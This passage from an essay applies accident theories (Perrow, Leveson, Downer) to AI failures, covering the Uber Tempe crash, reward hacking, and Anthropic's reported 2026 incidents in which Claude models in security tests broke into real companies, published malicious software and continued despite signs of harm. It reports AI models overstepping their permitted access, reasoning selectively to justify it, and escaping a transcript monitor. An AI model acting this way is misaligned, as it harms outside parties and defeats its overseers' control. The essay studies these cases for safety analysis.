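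Leveson makes the same argument about organizations, using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium and killed 193 people. It left port with its bow doors open. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light for them, and the open car deck let the water run to one side as the ship turned. Leveson argues that the people who designed the ship, planned the schedule and managed the port each made reasonable decisions given the information they had. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, so it is hard to call everyone reliable. But a sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely, so the open doors alone were not enough to sink the ferry.

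Leveson now calls cases like the lander "component interaction accidents," but in 2004 she called them "system accidents" and credited Perrow with the term, although his definition requires several failures and hers doesn't require any. She also uses "component failure accident" for any accident caused by failures, even several in a cascade, whereas Perrow uses it only for failures in an anticipated sequence. Part of their disagreement is about the word "failure." Perrow counts a bad design as a failure. Leveson says a part fails only if it doesn't meet its requirements, so a part that meets them hasn't failed, even if a necessary requirement was missing.

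### A reasonable belief that was false

The lander's engineers knew about the false signals, but other accidents come from dangers that experts had good reason to rule out. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technological assumption proves wrong, even though there were reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand.

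Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On April 28, 1988, the Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about eighteen feet of the cabin's upper skin tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but the accident killed a flight attendant and seriously injured eight other people. A part did break, and Downer agrees that Perrow would call this a component failure accident, yet the same design had passed its tests.

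Boeing had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. A torn panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out gently, and the design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and it tore as they had predicted. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, and no major cracks appeared.

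But the test fuselage was new, well bonded and dry. The Aloha plane was 19 years old, its metal sheets were poorly bonded, and it flew in warm, salty air. Salt water seeped between the sheets and corroded them, and tiny cracks formed at neighboring rivet holes. The cracks then suddenly joined into one more than 40 inches long, and the straps couldn't stop it.

Boeing's engineers believed that fatigue depended mainly on how many times a fuselage was pressurized, so they tested that. The same belief made the design seem safe and determined what the test measured, so the test couldn't show that the belief was wrong. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives a similar example from biology. A company altered a soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added the leftover sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil with wheat growing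 in it, the wheat died within two weeks. The American regulator's initial tests used sterile soil, in which the bacterium had no other microbes to interact with. People still dispute how near the company came to releasing it. Downer argues more broadly that an unlimited number of things might matter to a test, so nobody can be certain of having included all the ones that do.

The official account of the Aloha accident is much more critical of the airline and its regulator. According to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the probable cause was that the airline's maintenance program did not detect the failed bonding and the fatigue damage. The Flight Safety Foundation lists contributing factors from the same investigation, including poor supervision by the airline's management and poor evaluation by the regulator. *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988* quotes the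 investigators, who also believed that the airline had "sufficient information" about the joints to find and repair the damage. Downer replies that American accident reports customarily assign blame, that the airline said it had complied with every federal mandate, and that few if any sanctions followed.

Both accounts can be right, because they explain different parts of the accident. People knew that these joints could separate and crack, so the airline could have found the damage. Engineers had good reasons to believe that any such cracks would grow slowly and that the straps would contain a tear. They were wrong, and only this error is epistemic in Downer's sense.

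Downer thinks epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative technology and tend to recur until someone finds the false belief. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because stress concentrated at the corners of their square windows. Once investigators understood this, designers stopped using square windows. According to Downer, aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminum with newer materials because they would have given up decades of such lessons. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, he extends the argument to reactors, deep-sea drilling platforms and other machines that must not fail.

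### Wrong objectives as wrong requirements

The robot that knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box looks a lot like the computer at the English plant. The two cases are the same kind of accident only if four things are true.

1. The reward has to be a requirement. It is, in the sense that matters here: people write it down before the system runs, it states formally what the system should achieve, and they can get it wrong.
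2. The robot has to meet the requirement. It moves the box and earns the reward, so in Leveson's sense it has not failed.
3. The requirement has to omit something that the whole system needs. Leveson separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. Making chemicals is a plant's mission, and not poisoning the neighbors is a constraint. The robot's designers wrote down the mission and left out the constraint not to break anything on the way.
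4. Greater reliability must not be a remedy. A robot that moves the box by the same route every time will hit the vase every time.

All four are true of the vase and of the robot that covers its camera to avoid seeing messes, whose reward depends on its feedback rather than on the state of the room. Leveson wrote in 2004 that control software contributes to most accidents in complex systems by satisfying incorrect requirements, so accidents from a wrong objective would not have seemed unusual to her.

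Her method also helps somewhat with the problem that nobody can list every breakable thing in a room. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with no more than about seven to ten hazards, each described for the system as a whole. "The robot damages objects in the room" covers the vase, the lamp and the fish tank without naming them. With that hazard written down, the designers would at least know what their reward had left out, but someone would still have to turn it into a quantity that a learning program can measure, which was most of the original difficulty.

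The comparison works less well when the reward is right and the system learns the wrong thing anyway. After the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, investigators could find the gap in the software's written requirements. A trained model has no such document for its behavior, because engineers write the objective and choose the training data, and training determines the rest. The game-playing program that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, which nobody had written as a requirement. Leveson holds that if nobody has specified or even assumed a requirement, there can be no failure, since any behavior is acceptable. One could answer that the designers obviously assumed the program would go for the coin. In that case the program did not meet its requirement, and any resulting accident would be a component failure accident in Leveson's sense rather than an example of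 harm from parts that all work.

Training also searches for ways to score well, whereas nothing aboard the lander searched for a way to stop the engines early. The flaw in its software mattered because the legs happened to produce noise that triggered it. Suppose a random attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a loophole in the reward. After 100,000 independent attempts, the chance that none has exploited it is about 1 in 22,000, and once an attempt succeeds, training makes that behavior more common. Engineers can sometimes accept a flaw in ordinary software because the conditions that expose it are rare. That reasoning is much less safe for reward hacking, because exploiting the flaw raises the score.

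### Unfamiliar inputs and untested beliefs

A model that performs badly on unfamiliar inputs is more like the Aloha fuselage. Its developers believe the training data resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. They often test it on examples held back from the same data, so the test can't show that this belief is false, just as tests on a dry fuselage couldn't show the effect of salt water. Steinhardt's name-recognition program shows how far accuracy can fall when the belief is wrong.

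Leveson's definition of failure is hard to apply to these cases. She notes that if a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. By the same reasoning, a factory robot that uses harsh chemicals in an office has not failed if its requirements assumed a factory. The mistake was the assumption or the decision to use the robot in an office.

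Downer's definition, however, requires the false belief to have been reasonable, and many machine learning accidents don't meet that condition. Machine learning researchers have known about distributional shift for years, so only the particular mismatch can surprise them, and sometimes even that is easy to find. Google's developers, for example, could have counted how many of their training pictures showed people of color. A mistake like that is closer to Turner's failures of foresight than to Boeing's misunderstanding of fatigue. The comparison with Downer is strongest when developers have tested a wide range of conditions and nobody had reason to try the one that led to the accident.

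If such cases are common, AI companies will find it hard to copy the aircraft industry's way of dealing with them. Downer quotes the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, who told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process." Aircraft designs changed slowly enough for the lessons of one crash to apply to the next generation of planes. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model's blind spots may not apply to its successor.

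### Hazard analysis for AI systems

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues for applying Leveson's field to AI and draws seven lessons from her work. Dobbe argues that whether an AI system does harm depends partly on where people use it, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. Designers therefore can't make it safe through choices about the model or algorithm alone, and a hazard analysis has to include all of these factors.

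The argument is persuasive about systems as people use them. Suppose a hospital's model ranks patients by urgency, and the nurses have no time to question the ranking. A more accurate model would help, but so would another nurse, and an engineer who looked only at the model would not suggest hiring one. Analyzing the whole system would not show how to make the model more accurate, so system safety adds to research on training methods without replacing it.

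The usual tool for this work is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Analysts identify losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of the controllers and their feedback. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous for the controller to omit it, take it when it shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Then they work out how each dangerous case could happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends the method for AI partly because it can find dangerous situations in which every part of a control loop works properly.

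In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers applied STPA to their own tool, which uses a language model for hazard analysis. An engineer might rely on such a tool to decide whether a machine is safe, so a mistake in the tool could lead to an accident elsewhere. The researchers treated the language model as one of several controllers, along with a layer of automatic checks, a component that compares votes, a gate that controls when a report can leave the system, and the engineer on call.

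The researchers found several hazards. The tool could call the model without logging the call, or attribute two documents to different versions of the model without notice. It could email a report that still had unresolved errors. The written principles that guide the model could change between runs, and someone could steer the analysis of a machine by tampering with its description. They derived a safety constraint from each hazard. For the email, an obvious constraint is that the gate must not release a report until someone has resolved its errors.

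Experienced software engineers would recognize most of these problems and might have found some without STPA. The researchers describe them as properties of the tool around the model, not of any single model. That makes them easier to fix, since a programmer can write a rule for the gate directly. It also limits what STPA can do about the model itself, because the analysis can lead to a requirement that someone catch the model's wrong answers but can't explain why training produced them.

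## The same events under each definition

The box-moving robot knocking over the vase is a machine learning accident under all three of the 2016 wordings. For Perrow, it is at most an incident. He looked at how damage affects the system, and here the output continues because the box still arrives. The vase may not be part of the system. Perrow could count the gap in the reward as a design failure, but a system accident needs several failures that interact.

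Perrow's classification can change if the room does. Suppose water from the vase runs into a floor socket and cuts power to the building's wireless network, which is on the same circuit. The other robots lose the signal that warns them about people and stop where they are, and one of them blocks a fire door. Nobody anticipated a connection between the vase and the fire door, and the work has stopped, so this looks like a small system accident. The flaw in the reward is the same as before, so a researcher following "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) would make the same repair in both cases. Perrow would want the network on its own circuit, though that would not protect the vase.

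The example involves too few people to be an organizational accident. Turner or Vaughan would need to know whether anyone had seen the robot break things during trials, and what they did about it. Leveson would need to know whether the people in the office mind losing a vase. Real events provide more of this information.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman at 39 miles an hour. She was crossing the road with a bicycle, well away from any crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) identifies her as Elaine Herzberg, 49. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental software and put one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

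The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
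| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

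Uber had designed the software to wait one second before any emergency braking because the company was worried about false alarms. The operator got no alert during that second. If braking within set limits still could not prevent the crash, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound a warning, and the operator was supposed to intervene. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

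A rough calculation shows which of these choices mattered most. A car's stopping distance is:

*d = v² ÷ 2a*

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43.2 miles an hour and was about 73 feet from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Uber's software would not brake harder than 0.71 g, which needs about 87 feet, and it also limited how suddenly the braking could build up. The crash was therefore unavoidable at that point partly because of limits Uber had chosen. Even with harder braking, any delay would probably have meant a slower collision instead of none.

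Within those limits, the one-second wait made little difference. If the software had started braking at once, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. But 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had enough room to stop even within those limits, so the earlier failure to predict her path mattered more than the wait.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's failures in assessing risk, supervising operators and keeping them alert, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The others were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber's managers could check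 recordings of operators at the wheel but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

Nobody at Uber wanted the car to behave like this, so the crash fits two of the 2016 wordings reasonably well. The third requires the results to be unexpected, and it is doubtful that they were, since Uber put an operator in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes.

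Under Perrow's definitions, the crash clearly counts as an accident only if the system is the whole testing program, because Herzberg was not a component of the system and the car had damage only to its front end. Even then, it is probably a component failure accident. The software missed someone, and the operator who was supposed to catch the mistake was not watching. The arrangement's designers could have described that sequence in advance, and the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of relying on automation that usually works. The best candidate for an unanticipated interaction is inside the software, where a change of label erased the history needed for prediction.

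The case fits the definition of an organizational accident much more clearly. In Reason's terms, Uber had removed two defenses, the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking, and made little use of a third, the recordings. It is less clear that Vaughan's normalization of deviance applies, because the NTSB mostly describes safety arrangements that Uber lacked rather than standards that had eroded.

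Leveson's model also fits the crash. The automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software followed its braking rules, and the operator got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune. If that is right, better software alone would have saved her. An attentive operator would probably have saved her too, since the NTSB thought the operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When more than one remedy would have been enough, the choice of "the" cause depends a good deal on who is choosing.

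### Real cases in the 2016 categories

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare three of the five 2016 research problems with real cases, including this one. They classify the Tempe case under safe exploration, the problem of learning without doing harm, because companies use test drives to collect data for later versions. They argue that such cars were in public testing and people expected them to fail. An explanation of the case therefore needs to show why the safety measures around the car did not work.

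The fit is loose because the NTSB identifies a particular version of Uber's software, with fixed rules for emergencies, and does not describe the car itself as experimenting. But Uber was experimenting, and it exposed strangers on the road to risk to improve its system, which is the ethical problem Raji and Dobbe have in mind.

They pair Tempe with a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The car's driver assistance did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it at any time but did not, and the NTSB named overreliance on automation as one of the causes. Machine learning researchers had treated human override as a problem of building systems that people can safely interrupt, but being interruptible did not prevent the Florida crash.

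Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding on the Tempe crash when they write that it declared Uber's safety culture the official cause. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributed the contributing factors to safety culture. It ranked safety culture below the operator's distraction, whereas in the Virginia bus crash it included the company's neglect in the probable cause.

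Their other cases are further from what most people would call accidents. For negative side effects, they discuss a lawsuit against Netflix over the exposure of subscribers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They also mention poorly paid workers who label training data. The company made these choices, and no machine did anything unexpected. For scalable oversight, they discuss a cancer advice system that IBM developed with the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept its developers from getting patient records, so they relied on guidelines and published studies. The system adapted poorly when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers. But the program shut down before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients, so it apparently hurt nobody.

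These examples do support a narrower criticism, that the 2016 definitions are little help when the designer wants something that is bad for other people. Raji and Dobbe also say that official reports rarely attribute such cases to a technical malfunction. The few cases they chose can't show how often that is true, and the Tempe report puts considerable weight on the software's design.

### Security tests that reached real companies

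Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic tests how well the model can hack. In one kind of test, capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2026, some of these tests reached real organizations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test environment, owned by an outside firm called Irregular, had an open connection by mistake.

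Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents across six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and took data from its systems. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The software ran on 15 outside systems, which gave the model access to a real security company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model could not reach its practice target, looked for alternatives and broke into a real company's systems. The model stopped when it recognized that the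 company was real.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," where a harness is the software around a model that runs a test. It gave two main reasons. First, the prompts had said there was no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to think real systems were part of the exercise. Second, the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which suggested that more advanced models might respond better, although Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

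A month later the company no longer ranked the causes this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) names "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues." On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer assessment of those two issues. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when that could do harm. The assessment also discloses a fourth incident, from January 2026, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad.

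### The evidence behind the change

The July diagnosis relied heavily on each model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In September, having since run experiments, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

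In the first, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions from the original run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated the result as a sign of the real internet in only 1 percent of its actions. It had described the result as part of the simulation in 72 percent and had not addressed the question in 27 percent.

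The prompt may explain some of this gap. The copies had not read its statement that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its instructions ought to give that some weight. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. If the false belief had led to the attack, weakening it should have made attacks less common.

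The belief mattered in extreme cases. When researchers inserted a statement that a system was definitely on the public internet, the model gave up its original plan in every replay, though in 22 percent it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's own recent actions also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

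The model's answers were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when researchers described the reply as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of doubts it did not write down, but considers those results inconclusive.

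The research model looked worse in September than in July. When it was deciding whether its surroundings were real, it had read only 31 percent of its evidence as signs of the real internet. Separate copies judged 66 percent of that evidence to be such signs. Researchers also replayed the moment when the model recognized a real company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. The behavior that had encouraged Anthropic in July may therefore have been luck.

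How lucky depends on something the experiment could not measure. If each further stretch of ten actions carried a separate 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the chance of having stopped after *k* stretches would be:

*P = 1 − 0.945ᵏ*

That reaches about one half at 12 stretches, or 120 actions. But if a model that doesn't stop early is effectively set to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic raises both possibilities and does not know which is more accurate.

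By contrast, Opus 4.7 said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real when asked, and in 75 percent it also said that it had authorization. When researchers asked who had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that it did not have permission. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed its behavior. The share of replays in which it acted against the company fell from about 69 percent to 23 percent with a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction.

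These percentages come from a few original transcripts, and Anthropic used AI models to grade most of the results. The replays also start after a model has already done questionable things, which may make further bad behavior more likely. The evidence against the July diagnosis comes from the comparisons between conditions, which are more reliable than the individual rates.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with wide access to transcripts and employees. The first agreement was for eight weeks and allows extensions. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so both diagnoses still come only from the company. METR published two other assessments in the meantime. One was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The other, *Independent Assessment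 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that assessment. If it did the same with the incident investigation, outsiders would have trouble checking the conclusions.

### One cause or two

The two diagnoses mostly concern different steps in the same sequence of events. In September, Anthropic still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been closed off as intended. It also thought that a model should behave well when other protections fail. These views are compatible. Let *q* be the chance that a test environment has an open connection by mistake, and *r* the chance that a model attacks real systems when the connection is open. The chance of an incident in one test is then *qr*, and halving either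 number halves the risk.

Anthropic has rough figures for *r* from a simulated exercise it built with a similar fault and no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Taken at face value, these figures mean that moving to a newer model cuts the risk by five eighths. A check that caught five of every eight open connections would reduce the risk by the same amount.

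One reason not to take the figures at face value is that the newer models did harmful things only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar dispute over a separate case, in which Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize a test.

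That British case shows that the behavior can occur without the configuration error. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorized actions. The error can also cause trouble with models that Anthropic did not train. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm's tests had also led models from OpenAI and Meta to compromise real systems. A spokesperson called these cases and Anthropic's "the exact same evaluation-environment issue."

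The diagnoses do conflict on one factual question, whether the models had a reasonable but false belief. In July, Anthropic thought they arguably did. The September experiments make that hard to maintain for Mythos 5. It is still partly true of the research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found some misleading evidence.

The two causes also affected each other, which the product *qr* leaves out. The prompt's false claim that there was no internet made the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if a misconfigured network makes such a claim false.

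Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, had proposed a year earlier that investigators should expect joint causes. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting in the world, for instance by using a browser or running code. Their framework sorts the causes of an agent's mistakes into three groups:

1. **System factors** come from development, such as training data, learning methods and the surrounding software.
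2. **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives.
3. **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice. The term describes behavior and does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

In this framework, system factors and contextual factors lead to errors. The contextual factors are the open connection, the false prompt and the missing limits on where to search. Mythos 5 made an error of understanding when it noticed the signs that it was on the real internet but misinterpreted them, and it then made a bad choice. Whatever in its training made these errors likely is a system factor, and the September assessment found no single root cause in the training. The July diagnosis concentrated on the contextual factors, while the September assessment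 concentrated on the errors.

Ezell and colleagues also specify what information investigators need to identify each kind of cause. Investigators need logs of everything the agent received, wrote and did, documentation of how developers built and changed it, and details of its tools. In serious cases, they may need the model itself to reconstruct the event. The paper's example is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described what had happened but didn't give outsiders enough information to tell whether the model had failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or had recognized them and obeyed. The same was true of Anthropic's incidents in July. The September results required replays that only someone with access to the models could run. Ezell and colleagues had also warned that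 a model's written reasoning does not always match what produces its actions, and Anthropic later admitted a mistake close to the one they warned about.

None of the framework's three groups is specifically about management, although the framework borrows from a method for analyzing aviation accidents in which two of the four levels are organizational influences and unsafe supervision. An investigator could therefore fill in every heading for Anthropic's incidents without asking why nobody was watching the tests.

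### Which kind of accident it was

If the July diagnosis were the whole explanation, the incidents would not be machine learning accidents under the strictest 2016 wording, because a badly configured network is not an error in the machine learning itself. If the September diagnosis is also right, they probably are. Under the classification in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they are accidents if the models did not realize what they were doing and misalignment if they did. Months of experiments have not settled whether Mythos 5 realized what it was doing.

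Perrow's definition of a system accident fits these events better than it fits Tempe. In the Opus 4.7 case, a fictional company happened to have almost the same name as a real one, the connection was open, and the model could not solve the exercise as intended. The research model's practice target was set to shut down after 24 hours, so a long run left the model with a task and nothing to attack. In the fourth incident, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work, and the model tried seven more times. None of these faults would have mattered much alone, and nobody seems to have anticipated the combinations.

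But the damage was to other people's systems, and the testing continued. On a strict reading of Perrow, these events, like the vase, are therefore incidents at most. (AI researchers use "incident" differently. Under the OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, an incident requires actual harm, and an event that could lead to harm but hasn't is a hazard.) The events also lacked the tight coupling that Perrow thought dangerous. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time for someone to step in. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April.

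Someone who studies organizations would investigate that delay. Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Each side had misunderstood what the other was providing, much like the failures between organizations that Turner studied. Anthropic had also described milder forms of both behaviors in earlier documents about its models, so the hazard was not entirely new. Whether this was drift, in Vaughan's sense, depends on whether the company's standards for such tests had loosened over time, which the published accounts do not show.

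Using Leveson's approach, an analyst would start from a constraint, such as "a model under test must not act on systems outside the exercise," and look for what enforced it. The prompt did not state this constraint, and the network did not enforce it. Real-time monitoring could have enforced it, depending on what the monitor reads. When Anthropic later ran one type of monitor on the transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The same reasoning had misled the company in July. A second type of monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

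Each approach leads an investigator to different evidence and different repairs:

| | Machine learning accident | System accident | Organizational accident | Leveson's accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A model and its training | A technical system and its operators | One or more organizations | All the controls, from software to regulators |
| Cause sought | A flaw in the objective, training or implementation | Failures that interact in unanticipated ways | Decisions, pressures and discounted warnings | A missing or ineffective control |
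| Evidence needed | Training records, logs and replays | The exact sequence, and what designers had anticipated | Memos, budgets and testimony, including from places without accidents | Requirements, commands and feedback |
| Remedy suggested | Better rewards, training and tests | Simpler, looser designs, or none at all | Safety staff with the power to stop work | Constraints that someone or something enforces |
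| Blind spot | Managers, contractors and bystanders | Harm outside the system, and disasters people foresaw | Hazards that nobody knew about | Why training produced the behavior |

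## Applying Perrow's theory to AI

Since 2016, some writers have argued that AI failures are "normal accidents," or soon will be. Most adopt Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but few show that a particular AI system has the interacting parts his argument depends on. Whether a system has these parts affects the choice of remedy, because simpler designs and more slack are good remedies for system accidents but would not fix a badly chosen reward.

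### Who says accidents are inevitable

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is an early application of Perrow's theory to weapons that would choose their own targets. It defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which a system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents similarly a few months later, but referred to the designer's intentions instead of the operator's. Scharre draws on Perrow to explain why failures happen and to conclude that they are inevitable over a long enough period.

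In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) extends the claim to AI in general. He loosely divides AI's problems into "(ab)use" and "accident," and treats "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as early research on accidents. He then argues that AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents, because many algorithms are black boxes and many applications act too fast for people to step in. He concludes that regulators should expect such accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability."

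In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) write that it is "only a matter of time" before AI has a normal accident. They also use "accident" for ordinary malfunctions, such as a voice assistant offering pornography to a child who had asked for a song.

Dietterich borrows less from Perrow in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argues that whether catastrophe is inevitable depends on the organization using the AI, which should copy the habits of high reliability organizations. In one of his examples, police in South Wales used face recognition in 15 deployments at public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms. A careful police force could have people check every alarm, but this wouldn't be possible for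 an officer with a body camera who is facing someone believed to be armed, so Dietterich would not deploy the technology there. Although he doesn't mention coupling, his example illustrates it, because an error that is harmless when people have time to check it could be deadly when they don't.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, turn to Perrow for lessons about how institutions might govern AI together. They warn that collaborating institutions can become dependent on one another and entangle their operations in unexpected ways. These risks resemble tight coupling and interactive complexity, but between institutions instead of machines.

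*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) presents a method for scoring the risk of a system accident. An analyst picks something that the AI controls, rates the coupling and complexity around it, and reads the risk from a table. For a robot vacuum cleaner's movement around a home, both ratings are moderate and the risk is medium. For the cleanliness of the floor, the risk is low, because the floor either gets cleaned or slowly gets dirty. The analyst rates the AI itself on separate scales, such as how autonomous it is and whether it can hack its reward.

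| | What "accident" means | What counts as the system | Are accidents inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Behavior the operator did not intend, with Perrow's causes | A weapon, its operators and its surroundings | Yes, given enough use |
| Maas | Operational failure rather than (ab)use, with Perrow's causes | Sensors, algorithms and operators together | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Dietterich | A catastrophic error | A human organization and its AI | Not if the organization is reliable enough |
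| Critch and Krueger | Perrow's own sense | Hazardous technologies and the institutions that oversee them | They make no such claim about AI |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Perrow's sense for the larger system, the 2016 problems for the AI | An AI component and whatever it affects | In principle, but perhaps not within a system's lifetime |
| Bianchi and colleagues | AI "gone wrong," including minor malfunctions | Models that companies increasingly connect | Yes, in time |

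### Two Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's main military evidence is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He presents both shootdowns as normal accidents, but only the second fits Perrow's definition well.

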